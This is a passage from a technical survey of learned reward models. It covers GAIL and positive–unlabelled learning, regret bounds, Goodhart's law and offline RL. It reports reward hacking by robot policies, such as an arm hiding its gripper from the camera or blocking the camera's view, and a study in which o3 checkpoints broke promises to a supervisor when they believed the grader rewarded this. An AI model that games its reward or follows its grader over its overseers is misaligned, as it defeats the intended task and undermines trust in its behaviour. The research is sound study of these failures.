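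VICE treats every state the policy reaches as a negative example, including states where the cylinder is at the target. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, does the same with full demonstrations. Its discriminator estimates the probability D(s) that a state came from the expert, and the agent's reward in the version below is −log(1 − D(s)). *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes how training alternates between the discriminator, which learns to tell the expert's states from the agent's, and the agent, which learns to reach states more like the expert's.

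With unlimited data, the best discriminator's output, D, is the expert's share of the visits to each state. Once the agent visits every state as often as the expert, D is 0.5 everywhere and the reward is a constant 0.69. With 50 demonstrations, a large network can memorise the recordings and use the lighting or the position of an unrelated object to give the agent's states a D of 0.01, which lowers the reward to 0.01. An agent that lifts an object as well as the expert then receives almost no reward.

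Xu and Denil observed this in their lifting task. As training continued, GAIL's discriminator still recognised the demonstrations it had trained on but classified more and more of the expert's other demonstrations as failures, because it had learned to recognise particular recordings rather than successful lifting.

The problem persists in current work. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) reports that when researchers froze a policy and kept training its discriminator, the policy's rewards varied widely. According to *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a discriminator that becomes overconfident early can also score poor behaviour close to one. *PDM* (2026), on legged robots, reports that randomness in the agent's recorded behaviour prevents the discriminator from overfitting, but that too much makes the reward less informative.

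A reward model fitted only to labelled states tends to make the opposite error. The network outputs a score for any image, including kinds that nobody labelled. Some of these scores will be too high, and the optimiser searches for those states. Xu and Denil trace both errors to how methods treat the agent's unlabelled states. These states are a mixture of successes and failures in unknown proportions, but GAIL counts them all as failures, and an ordinary reward model ignores them during training.

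### The positive–unlabelled correction

*Positive–unlabelled learning* trains a classifier from known successes and such a mixture. Let η be the share of successes among the unlabelled states. The average of any quantity over the unlabelled states is then

unlabelled average = η × (success average) + (1 − η) × (failure average)

Rearranging this gives the contribution of the failures without a single labelled failure:

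(1 − η) × (failure average) = unlabelled average − η × (success average)

Suppose a classifier accepts 90% of the known successes and 55% of the unlabelled states. For any assumed η, the formula then gives the classifier's false-positive rate, the share of failures it accepts.

| Assumed share of successes, η | Calculation | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | (0.55 − 0.3 × 0.9) / 0.7 | 40% |
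| 50% | (0.55 − 0.5 × 0.9) / 0.5 | 20% |
| 70% | (0.55 − 0.7 × 0.9) / 0.3 | −27% |

The last row is impossible, so η can't be 70%. The highest value consistent with these figures is 0.55 / 0.9, or about 61%. At that value, the classifier would accept no failures.

To train the classifier, a program applies the same formula to its loss. Let P⁺ be the average penalty on known successes for not looking like successes. Let P⁻ and U⁻ be the average penalties on known successes and on unlabelled states for not looking like failures. The estimated total loss is

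η P⁺ + U⁻ − η P⁻

The term U⁻ counts every unlabelled state as a failure, as GAIL does. Subtracting η P⁻ cancels the penalty this places on unlabelled states that are successes.

Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017) show in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* that this estimate fails with flexible networks. Suppose η is 50% and each penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A perfect classifier accepts half the unlabelled states, so its estimated loss is 0 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. A network that memorises the known successes and rejects everything else has an estimated loss of 0 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, so minimising the estimated loss favours it over the perfect classifier. With a logarithmic penalty, the estimate can fall without limit.

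Since the true loss on failures can't be negative, Kiryo and colleagues stop its estimate from falling below zero:

η P⁺ + max(0, U⁻ − η P⁻)

The program trains on small batches. If the estimate for a batch falls below a chosen tolerance, the program adjusts the network to raise that estimate. Kiryo and colleagues tested this by training a network to separate even from odd handwritten digits, using 100 labelled even digits and 59,900 unlabelled digits. With the original estimate, the loss on new digits stopped improving while the training loss fell below zero. The non-negative version finished with the lowest loss on new digits, lower than that of a network trained on 100 labelled even digits and 50 labelled odd digits.

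### Tests on a walker and a robot arm

Xu and Denil applied the non-negative version in two ways. The first replaces GAIL's discriminator: the expert's states are the known successes, and the agent's states are unlabelled. The second adds a filter to an ordinary reward model. A separate network estimates whether the reward model is reliable in a given state, using the labelled states as positives and the agent's states as the unlabelled mixture. If this network's output is above 0.5, the agent receives the predicted reward, and otherwise it receives zero. Rewards in these tasks are never negative, so the agent has nothing to gain from seeking out states that the filter rejects. (The paper's expanded loss formula swaps the expert's and the agent's states, which is probably a misprint. Its general formula matches the derivation above.)

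The experiments used three simulated tasks. A two-legged walker had to move forward while keeping its body upright. A robot arm had to lift a toy banana in one task and stack a red cube on a blue one in another. The reward models received only camera images, while the policies received exact positions and joint angles to speed up learning. The walker and lifting tasks each had 50 recorded trajectories, and stacking had 200. At 400 steps per episode, lifting had up to 20,000 labelled states.

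In the imitation tests, the recordings came from an expert policy trained on the true reward. Each result is an average over five trials.

- On the walker, every method came close to the expert, including the original GAIL.
- In lifting, the original GAIL overfitted from the start and learned nothing. GAIL with randomly altered images and other regularisation did learn, but the non-negative method learned faster and came close to the expert.
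- In stacking, the discriminator of the regularised GAIL began to overfit after about 10 million steps. The non-negative method did much better but fell short of the best possible performance.

The recordings for the tests with labelled rewards came from policies at every stage of training, from random movement to mastery. One baseline trained several reward models from different random starting points and used their lowest prediction as the reward. If four models give a useless pose 0.9 and the fifth gives it 0.1, the agent receives a reward of 0.1. On the walker, this ensemble beat a single reward model at first, but its performance soon deteriorated. The models had all learned from the same labels, and in some states none of them was reliable.

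Another baseline used a filter that treated all the agent's states as unreliable. It did well on the walker, but in both arm tasks it improved at first and then got worse, because the filter overfitted to the labelled recordings. The positive–unlabelled filter without the non-negative limit also worked on the walker but did no better than the other baselines in lifting. Only the non-negative filter matched training on the true reward in lifting, and it also reached the best possible performance in stacking.

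The policies trained on an unfiltered reward model exploited it differently in each task:

- The walker held a walking pose without moving.
- In lifting, as already described, the arm hid its gripper from the camera and kept its reward after dropping the banana.
- In stacking, the arm blocked the camera's view of all the objects.

The non-negative filter cut the reward in all three cases. In lifting, it did so as soon as the gripper left the picture, before the banana fell, so it was responding to an unfamiliar image rather than to the failure. It would also withhold the reward from a successful lift that looked unfamiliar.

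People can make the same mistake as these reward models. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of such incidents, retells one from 2017 in which people judged from a single camera view whether a simulated robot hand was holding an object. The agent learned to place the hand in front of the object, which looked like a grasp from that angle.

Xu and Denil also tested how a harmless visual difference affected their methods. After collecting the recordings, they changed the other objects in the tray from cubes to taller blocks, so the discriminator could easily tell the agent from the expert. Both non-negative methods still beat the versions that treat agent behaviour as negative, and the filtered reward remained close to optimal.

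### The share of successes is an assumption

The results depend on η, which somebody has to choose, although Xu and Denil state that their approach improves both kinds of reward learning "without any additional assumptions". In lifting, a low η made the discriminator reject nearly everything, a high one made it accept nearly everything, and the best value was 0.5. Xu and Denil found their settings by hyperparameter search, and the values differed between tasks. For imitation, they used 0.25 for the walker, 0.5 for lifting and 0.7 for stacking. As with MESSI, a developer can compare settings this way only when the true reward is available.

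The data aren't enough to answer the question either. In the example above, an η of 30% with a false-positive rate of 40% and an η of 50% with a rate of 20% both fit the observations exactly. A program can only calculate an upper limit on η, such as the 61% above. Testing many classifiers can lower this limit, but the limit reaches the true share only if some kinds of state occur among successes and never among failures. *Cost-Sensitive Unbiased Risk Estimation for Multi-Class Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2025) notes that simple estimates are too high when the two groups overlap, and describes a corrected estimator.

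The true share also changes during training, because an agent almost always fails at first and succeeds more often later. Suppose that throughout training the classifier accepts 90% of successes and 10% of failures, and the program sets η to 50%.

| Stage of training | True share of successes | Unlabelled states accepted | Estimated false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 5% | 14% | −62% |
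| Middle | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Late | 95% | 86% | 82% |

Only the middle estimate is right. Early in training, the estimate is negative, so nothing pushes the program to reject more failures. Late in training, the program is pushed to reduce an apparent 82% false-positive rate, which it does mostly by rejecting real successes. This is a milder form of GAIL's error. The pool of unlabelled states also contains the agent's older attempts, which slows the change but doesn't stop it. Xu and Denil acknowledge that a fixed η is not strictly correct, and suggest a schedule or a running estimate as future work.

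They also report that the discriminator accepted a growing share of the agent's states during training, and that this share settled near η. This is weak evidence that η was right, because a classifier that accepts every known success and brings the estimated loss on failures to zero will accept exactly a share η of the unlabelled states, whatever the true share of successes is.

Another assumption is that the known successes are representative. *A Unified and Stable Risk Minimization Framework for Weakly Supervised Learning* (2025) states the usual form of this assumption, which is that the chance of a success being labelled doesn't depend on what it looks like. An expert's smooth lifts are unlikely to be a random sample of all successful lifts. Suppose the classifier accepts 90% of the expert's successes, but only 50% of the agent's clumsier ones and 60% of the agent's failures. If half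 the agent's attempts succeed, the classifier accepts 55% of them overall. The formula again gives a false-positive rate of 20%, but the real rate is 60%, and the classifier accepts the agent's failures more often than its successes.

Mansouri and Ben-David (*Learning from positive and unlabeled examples*, 2025) note that most work assumes representative successes, a known η or both, and they prove how much data a learner needs when η is unknown. Moderate errors in η may do little harm. Kiryo and colleagues tried values up to 20% below or above the true share in image and text classification. Underestimates did more damage than overestimates, and on one image dataset the highest value gave the best result, possibly because it limited overfitting. But the true share was fixed in their experiments, whereas an agent's can go from almost zero to almost one.

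GAIL also assumes a value for η, zero, which becomes less accurate as the agent improves. The positive–unlabelled method replaces it with a number that the developer can adjust. This is an improvement, and the experiments support it, but the developer still has to know roughly how often the agent succeeds. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020), a successor for training on fixed data, set η to 0.5 throughout.

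### Later alternatives to a fixed share

Recent work on language models avoids η by adding other evidence about which of the agent's attempts are good. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, train a reward model on an expert's worked solutions. Citing earlier work, they argue that if all the agent's solutions count as negative, the reward model learns to recognise the expert's style instead of good reasoning. They therefore count the agent's solution as positive if its final answer matches the expert's, and add expert solutions with deliberate errors to the negatives so that both groups contain text in the expert's style.

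A matching answer is a rough label for an attempt, because flawed reasoning can lead to the right result. The method beat direct imitation in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset, counting the best of three reward settings for each. On school-level mathematics, one model scored 85.8% with a reward at the end of each solution, 70.1% with imitation, and 38.4% with a separate reward for every token.

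In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) give a critic the expert's answer and the agent's answer to the same question. The critic either tries to identify the expert's answer or declares a tie. Both the critic and the agent earn partial credit for a tie, so the critic doesn't have to guess once the agent's answers are as good as the expert's. Removing the tie option lowered the agent's accuracy from 41.3% to 38.6%.

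The critic also trains on old answers. Without them, performance swung up and down and then collapsed, which Cai and colleagues attribute to the agent cycling through tricks the critic had forgotten. A small model trained with the full method solved 54.4% of a set of number puzzles, compared with 57.7% when trained with a program that checks answers and 40.7% when trained by imitation.

### Exploits that look familiar

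Several robot reward models also learn from successes alone. *Dream2Reward* (2026) estimates how the scene should change at each step of a successful attempt and rewards the robot for producing that change. *RARM* (2026) compares an attempt with a single successful demonstration and gives a reward only when its confidence is high that the robot has progressed along the demonstration, so it rewards fewer false successes.

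General-purpose models that score images against a written instruction still often give high scores to failures. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), researchers trained an agent to assemble a nut using only rewards from such a model. The predicted reward rose during training, but the agent never completed the task. *Robometer* (2026) reports that another reward model, RoboReward, often gave 5 out of 5 when the robot handled the wrong object in a cluttered scene.

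Robometer has the same weakness, as the earlier example of the wrong drawer showed. A filter like Xu and Denil's would probably miss it, because a picture of any open drawer resembles the labelled successes. Luo and colleagues propose a check for this kind of failure before training. A developer runs the initial policy, sorts its attempts into successes, wrong-object failures and other failures, and scores them all with the reward model. The developer then compares the average score of the wrong-object failures with that of the attempts they could replace. If the wrong-object failures score higher, training will probably make them more common.

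On the drawer task, wrong-drawer attempts scored 0.61 on average, just below the 0.64 for successes and far above the 0.32 for all attempts. The policy could therefore raise its score by replacing aimless attempts with wrong-drawer ones. In a stacking task, the policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the wrong cube replaced stacking the right one. In one arrangement, Robometer scored wrong stacks at 0.67 and right ones at 0.55, and training raised wrong stacks from 20% to 69% of attempts. In two other arrangements, where the check predicted no such increase, wrong stacks fell from 18% to zero.

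The check gave the right prediction in all nine of Luo and colleagues' studies, although they made two of the predictions after training. It takes between 120 and 512 labelled attempts, compared with the 5,040 attempts in one training run. However, it only covers kinds of failure the developer has thought of.

Luo and colleagues also found a fix that needs no labels. After each attempt in the simulator, a program returns every object the instruction doesn't mention to its original place, renders the pictures again and scores those instead. If the robot only pulled the upper drawer further open, the new pictures show that drawer where it started, so the attempt gets a low score. On the physical arm, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of attempts, compared with 24.2% for policies trained on the ordinary Robometer score, and succeeded about as often. The fix requires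 a simulator that can reset individual objects, so it doesn't work for a robot that learns only in the real world.

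## How optimisation turns a small reward error into a large loss

Developers usually check a learned reward by measuring its average error on labelled data. A small average error doesn't guarantee low regret, however many labels are used. Training makes a policy produce more of whatever the reward scores highly, so an error that was rare in the labelled data can become common in the policy's behaviour. This happens mainly with overestimates. If the reward undervalues something, the policy does less of it and the error matters less often, although the policy may miss a good option.

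### A reward that is wrong 1% of the time

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) shows the problem with a simple model. Good outputs have a true reward of 0 and bad outputs have a true reward of −1. The learned reward also gives good outputs 0, but it gives bad outputs a positive score, here +1. Suppose a language model produces bad outputs 1% of the time before optimisation. The learned reward is then right on 99% of outputs and wrong by 2 on the rest, so its mean squared error is 0.01 × 2² = 0.04. A developer who labels 100 random outputs has a 37% chance of seeing no bad ones.

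Training then maximises

expected learned reward − (1/β) × KL(new policy ‖ original policy)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Developers add the KL penalty because a policy that drifts too far from its starting point may exploit weaknesses in the reward model (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The number β is the optimisation strength, and a larger β means a weaker penalty.

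The best policy for this objective multiplies the original probability of each output by exp(β × learned reward) and rescales the results so they add up to 1. At β = 5, bad outputs get a weight of 0.01 × e⁵, or about 1.48, and good outputs keep their weight of 0.99. The share of bad outputs is therefore 1.48 / (1.48 + 0.99), or 60%.

The table compares this with a learned reward that is 0.2 too high for every output. Its mean squared error is also 0.04.

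| Optimisation strength β | Bad outputs when the reward overrates only them | Bad outputs when the reward is 0.2 too high everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 6.9% | 0.14% |
| 5 | 60% | 0.007% |
| 10 | 99.6% | less than 0.0001% |

The constant error does not change the policy that the true reward would have produced, because it multiplies every weight by the same factor and the rescaling cancels that factor.

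Making the error rarer gives little protection. If one output in 100 is bad, bad outputs reach half of the total at a strength of β = 4.6. If one in a million is bad, the mean squared error falls to 0.000004, but bad outputs still reach half at a strength of 13.8. Making bad outputs 10,000 times rarer only triples the strength needed, because the weights grow exponentially with β.

Dandapanthula and colleagues also applied the formula to a real language model. The model answered trivia questions after a user said they believed a wrong answer, and the researchers counted only the correct answer and the user's answer as possible outputs. Originally, the model chose the wrong answer 3.1% of the time. For the learned reward, they prompted the same model to act as a judge that rewards agreement with the user. At a strength of 4, the share of wrong answers rose to 37.7%. They made the judge flawed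 on purpose and calculated the optimised policy instead of training it, so the experiment shows how much a known flaw can grow but not how often such flaws occur.

### Large errors that do no harm

A reward error doesn't change the best policy if it is the same for every answer to a given question, even if it differs between questions. For example, if raters mark every answer to a rude question one point lower, the ranking of the answers to that question stays the same. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures the error that remains after subtracting its average for each question, and shows that bounding this centred error also bounds regret if the labelled data cover the relevant answers well enough.

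A reward model can be fitted to numerical ratings by predicting each rating or by predicting the difference between the ratings of two answers to the same question. Predicting differences removes the raters' bias against rude questions. But for linear reward models neither method is always better, because differences can be noisier than ratings.

Even a reward that looks badly wrong can produce good behaviour. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) fitted a reward model to an expert's moves in a small grid world, where the goal appeared at random in one of two corners. Adding a second goal block changed the model's outputs substantially, but policies trained on the learned and the true reward earned almost identical returns with or without the extra block. The paper describes this as the learned reward getting lucky. Neither a small nor a large average error therefore reliably predicts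 how well a policy will behave. A useful measure has to account for which outputs the error affects and how much the policy will favour them.

### A bound on regret

Dandapanthula and colleagues prove a bound that does this. Write R* for the true reward and R for the learned one:

regret ≤ (β / 2) × C × Var(R* − R)

Regret here includes the penalty for moving away from the original policy. In the example with β = 5, regret is 1.02. The bad outputs account for 0.60 of this, and the penalty accounts for almost all the rest.

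The *error variance*, Var(R* − R), measures how much the reward error varies across the labelled distribution. If the error is constant, the variance is zero and the bound guarantees zero regret. In the example, the variance is 0.0396, slightly less than the mean squared error, because it excludes the average error of 0.02.

The *coverage factor*, C, is the maximum ratio of an output's frequency under the optimised policy to its frequency in the labelled data. Bad outputs make up 1% of the labelled data and 60% of the optimised policy's outputs, so C is 60. If the policy could produce an output that never occurs in the labelled distribution, C would be infinite and the bound would give no guarantee.

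The *optimisation strength*, β, appears directly in the bound and also affects C. As β grows from 0, the coverage factor in the example rises from 1 towards 100, the value it would have if every output were bad.

The proof starts by mixing the two rewards gradually. For t between 0 and 1, let Rₜ = (1 − t)R + tR*, and let πₜ be the policy that optimisation would produce from Rₜ. The regret then has an exact formula:

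regret = β × ∫ (1 − t) Varₜ(R* − R) dt

The integral runs from 0 to 1, and Varₜ is the variance of the error over the outputs of πₜ. Nobody can measure Varₜ directly, because it depends on policies that have not been trained and on a true reward that is only partly known. But each πₜ produces any given output at most C times as often as the labelled distribution does, so Varₜ is at most C times the variance of the error on the labelled distribution. The integral of (1 − t) is 1/2, which gives the bound.

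For the example, the bound is 2.5 × 60 × 0.0396, or 5.9, nearly six times the real regret, so it is more useful for finding ways to reduce regret than for predicting it. A developer can lower β, but this gives up some of the improvement the reward could have brought. A developer can also use a pessimistic reward, which gives low scores to outputs that the labels cover poorly. Envelope sampling, the labelling method Dandapanthula and colleagues propose, chooses which outputs to label to minimise the worst possible C.

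Better coverage helps only if the reward model learns from the new labels. If half the labelled outputs were bad, C would fall from 60 to 2, but the same error would have a variance of 1, and the bound would still be 5. However, half the labels would show the error, so retraining the reward model on them could remove it.

### The geometry of Goodhart's law

In the two-output example, every increase in optimisation makes the policy worse. More often, optimising an imperfect reward improves the policy at first and then makes it worse. This is an instance of *Goodhart's law*, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why this happens in Markov decision processes.

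A policy's *occupancy measure* lists how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Multiplying each entry by the corresponding reward and adding the results gives the policy's expected return. If each list is a point in space, the points for all policies form a solid with flat faces, called a polytope, whose corners are policies that never choose at random. A reward function is a direction in this space, and the further a policy lies in that direction, the higher its return.

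Optimisation moves the policy in the direction of the learned reward. If that direction is less than 90° from the direction of the true reward, both returns rise. Eventually the policy reaches a face of the polytope and can't continue in the same direction. It then moves along the face in whichever direction still raises the learned return. This new direction may be more than 90° from the true reward, in which case the true return starts to fall.

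A two-dimensional example shows the same effect. A kitchen robot has three minutes per round, and it takes two minutes to wash a pot and one to rinse a cup. The cups are already clean, so the true reward is 1 per pot and 0 per cup, but the learned reward is 1 for either. The angle between the two reward vectors is 45°.

| Stage of optimisation | Pots per round | Cups per round | Learned return | True return |
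|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All three minutes in use | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| End | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

At first the robot has spare time, so it can do more of both jobs. Once its time runs out, it can increase the learned reward only by giving up one pot for every two extra cups. The direction of this change is 72° from the learned reward and 117° from the true one, so it raises the learned reward but lowers the true reward.

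Karwowski and colleagues derive an early-stopping rule from this picture. Suppose a developer knows that the true reward lies within an angle θ of the learned one. A change of policy at an angle φ to the learned reward can't lower the true return if φ + θ is at most 90°, so the developer stops training as soon as the sum exceeds 90°. In the kitchen, the sum is 0° + 45° = 45° in the first stretch and 72° + 45° = 117° in the second, so training stops at one pot and one cup. The rule avoids the collapse but doesn't find the best policy, which washes one and a half pots per round on average and ignores the cups.

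The rule requires an upper limit on θ, which depends on the unknown true reward. If the developer wrongly believes that the learned and true rewards are at most 10° apart, the sum in the second stretch is 82°, training continues, and the robot ends up washing no pots. If the developer allows for 90°, the rule gives no guarantee beyond the first stretch and would stop training at the slightest turn. The developer can't get the limit from the error on labelled data. In the two-output example, the mean squared error was only 0.04, yet the two rewards were 180° apart. The developer also needs to know the environment's dynamics, because they determine the shape of the polytope and which differences between rewards matter.

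Karwowski and colleagues tested how common the pattern is in simulated grids, trees and randomly generated environments. They drew pairs of random rewards, used one as the true reward, and mixed in increasing amounts of the other to make less accurate learned rewards. They modelled the partly optimised agent with the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models, which IRL applies to people, and gradually reduced the randomness. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The pattern therefore doesn't require a specially constructed reward, but that frequency may not carry over to rewards learned from human labels, whose errors aren't random.

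### Training a second agent on the same reward

Many systems train the reward model and the agent together. The agent acts, people compare clips of its behaviour, the reward model learns from the comparisons, and the agent trains on the updated reward. Good performance by the agent does not show that the final reward is good, because the agent was trained on a series of different rewards, each corrected around its behaviour at the time. The final reward by itself may not be enough to train an agent to do the task.

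In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) freeze the final learned reward, train a new agent on it from random initial behaviour, and score that agent with the true reward. A program generated the comparisons from the true reward using the Boltzmann rule, so the labels contained random noise but no systematic bias.

In an experiment with HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, McKinney and colleagues varied how long the first agent trained between rounds of comparisons, from 1 million steps in total to 8 million, and kept the number of comparisons the same. With more training, the first agent performed better, but new agents trained on its final reward performed worse.

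The likely reason is that after 8 million steps, the comparisons covered too narrow a range of behaviour. Nearly all of them were between clips of good running, whereas those with 1 million steps included bad, mediocre and good attempts. A new agent starts by moving at random, so a reward model trained on few examples of the transition from bad running to good guides it poorly. McKinney and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, and they saw no significant effect of this kind in their small grid environments.

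In a second experiment, an agent had to stay in the inner of two rooms joined by a doorway. The first agent rarely left the inner room, so few comparisons involved the outer one, and the reward model sometimes wrongly gave a state there the highest score. Some new agents did much better than the first, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing.

When McKinney and colleagues used the average of five reward models instead, every new agent did at least as well as the first. The five models had made different errors in the outer room, so averaging reduced the false peaks. Xu and Denil's ensemble failed on the simulated walker because its members had the same blind spots. An ensemble therefore helps when its members disagree about unfamiliar states, which they may not do.

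More recent rewards can pass the relearning test. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses human preferences to correct a flawed reward. New policies trained on the repaired rewards were close to optimal in simulations of traffic control, blood-glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In the glucose task, however, performance got worse when training lasted much longer than it had during the repair. The researchers recommend training a new policy for the same number of steps as the repair took. This is a simpler form of early stopping that needs no estimate of θ, but it relies on the new agent learning at about the same pace.

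### Refitting the reward as the policy changes

A developer can also keep updating the reward model to fit the outputs the policy now produces. Collecting new human comparisons would allow this, but it is expensive. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) instead reuse the old comparisons and reweight each one.

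The original reward model is the best fit to answers from the starting policy. If it is too simple to represent people's preferences exactly, the best fit for those answers will generally differ from the best fit for the current policy's answers. More labels from the starting policy don't solve this, because the model would still fit the wrong distribution. A weight on each comparison changes which distribution the model fits:

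weight = (current probability of both answers) / (original probability of both answers)

Under each policy, the probability of a comparison is the product of the probabilities of its two answers. If the current policy is three times as likely as the original to give the preferred answer and twice as likely to give the rejected one, the comparison counts six times.

The full method has three steps, which the program repeats:

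1. Train the policy on the current reward model, here for 100,000 samples.
2. Refit the reward model to the original comparisons with the new weights.
3. Measure the penalty for drift from the current policy instead of the original one, because the refitted reward should be more accurate near the current policy.

Ackermann and colleagues tested the method on summarising posts and answering chat requests. A larger reward model, rather than people, labelled the comparisons and judged the results. The table shows how often each method's answers beat reference answers. Standard reinforcement learning keeps the first reward model throughout.

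| Task and language model | DPO | Standard reinforcement learning | Corrected reward, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.4% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

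The improvement is consistent, but only part of it comes from reweighting. In a separate test, standard training won 59.6% of comparisons and the full method won 71.7%. Moving the reference point for the penalty while keeping the old reward model raised the win rate to 67.5%, about two thirds of the full gain. Each figure in this test comes from a single run.

The weights also had to be much closer to 1 than the theory prescribes. The probabilities of long answers can differ by enormous factors, so a few comparisons would otherwise dominate the fit. Ackermann and colleagues raise the weights to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into 1.014. This makes training more stable but removes most of the correction prescribed by the theory.

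Reweighting can't supply evidence that the labels don't contain. Applied to single outputs in the two-output example at a strength of 5, it would give a labelled bad output a weight of 60 and a good one a weight of 0.4. If the sample includes a bad output, the large weight makes the reward model fit that label closely. If the sample includes none, every weight is 0.4 and the fit doesn't change. The weight of 60 is also the coverage factor from the regret bound, and the error bound that Ackermann and colleagues prove for their method likewise grows in proportion to the largest weight.

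### Policies that respond to beliefs about the grader

In all these examples, the optimiser finds an error by producing an overrated output and receiving a high score. A language model that understands how developers train it could also represent the process that scores it and base its behaviour on what it believes that process rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this *reward-seeking* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*.

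Reward-seeking is hard to observe because a model that optimises for a high score behaves the same as one that follows its developers' intentions when the grader rewards what the developers intend. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained two copies of a partly trained model on false information that put these two aims in conflict. One copy was trained on invented articles, memos and other documents in which OpenAI's grader rewards completing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy was trained on documents with these preferences reversed. The documents described only what each party prefers and never showed a model acting on those preferences.

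The starting models came from different stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3, without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish its coding task. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise:

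| Stage of the run | Believes the grader rewards task completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The grader's influence grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later models followed the grader more when it conflicted with users, leadership or an invented EU law, though the rise was clear in some tests and uncertain in others. Their behaviour changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so they had not simply become more responsive to documents in general.

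To check the measurement, the researchers applied it to two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one style choice, the gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 points in the first model and from 2 to 15 points in the second. Redwood had independently judged that the training had affected the first model more strongly.

The o3 results come from one training run and mostly short coding tasks, and training on the documents may have changed the models in unintended ways. The results also don't measure errors in any real grader. The preferences in the documents were invented, and Højmark and colleagues did not train the models against a grader with those preferences, so the change in belief was enough to change the behaviour.

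This matters for grader errors because a reward-seeking model might exploit an error it has only read or reasoned about, before training has rewarded it for doing so. Testing the grader on the policy's past outputs would then miss the error, since those outputs contain no example of it. The 9% figure raises a related concern. The late model kept its promise nearly every time when it believed the grader valued honesty, so good behaviour under an accurate grader doesn't show how a model will behave when it believes the grader is wrong or absent.

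## When training on fixed data tolerates wrong rewards

In most of the failures described so far, the agent could search for behaviour that its reward function scored too highly. *Offline reinforcement learning* greatly limits this search because the agent learns from a fixed record of past behaviour and never acts during training. In several experiments, it produced good policies from inaccurate rewards, and even from rewards that were zero everywhere or had the wrong sign. These results are the strongest evidence against the view that reward errors are ruinous, although much of the good behaviour comes from the data.

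### Learning without acting

An offline agent might learn from a year of a delivery robot's logs. The logs contain each state, action and next state, with a reward for each step if somebody has supplied one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes offline learning as attractive where exploration is expensive, dangerous, slow or ethically impossible.

A typical program estimates the value of each recorded action as its reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. That action may never have been tried, so its value is only a network's estimate, and choosing the highest estimate favours those that are too high. If ten untried actions are all worth 0 and the estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages about 1.5. An agent that acts during training would try the action and correct the estimate,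 but an offline agent can't, so the error spreads to the values of earlier states even if every reward is right.

Offline algorithms therefore use *pessimism*, which means assuming the worst about whatever the data don't cover. Some lower the estimated values of rarely recorded actions, and others penalise the policy for departing from recorded behaviour. Researchers introduced pessimism to control errors in value estimates, but it also keeps the policy away from unfamiliar states, where a learned reward is least reliable.

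### A learned reward for a robot arm's recordings

Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020), in *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, tested how well offline training works with a learned reward. A simulated arm had four tasks, each with about 8,000 recorded episodes of up to 400 timesteps. The researchers trained a reward model on camera images from half of the episodes, used it to assign rewards to the whole record, and then trained a policy offline. They compared two kinds of label, both taken from the simulator's true reward:

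| Task | Episodes labelled only as successes | Episodes labelled at every timestep | Extra episodes labelled for validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put an object into a box | 181 | 28 | 89 |
| Insertion | 199 | 16 | 101 |
| Sliding | 206 | 19 | 76 |
| Stack a banana | 371 | 47 | 59 |

The *time-guided* method turns labels on whole episodes into labels on timesteps by assuming that success comes late. In episodes labelled successful, it labels timesteps up to a fixed time t₀ as failures and later ones as successes. It labels every timestep of the other episodes as a failure. Many of these labels are wrong, because t₀ is the same for all episodes and the other episodes include successes.

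The program then refines the labels iteratively. It splits the episodes into two halves and trains a classifier on each. Each classifier relabels the half it has not seen, and the program trains a new pair of classifiers on the new labels. This prevents a classifier from memorising its own labels, the confirmation bias that affects pseudo-labels, but it can't remove a mistake that both classifiers make.

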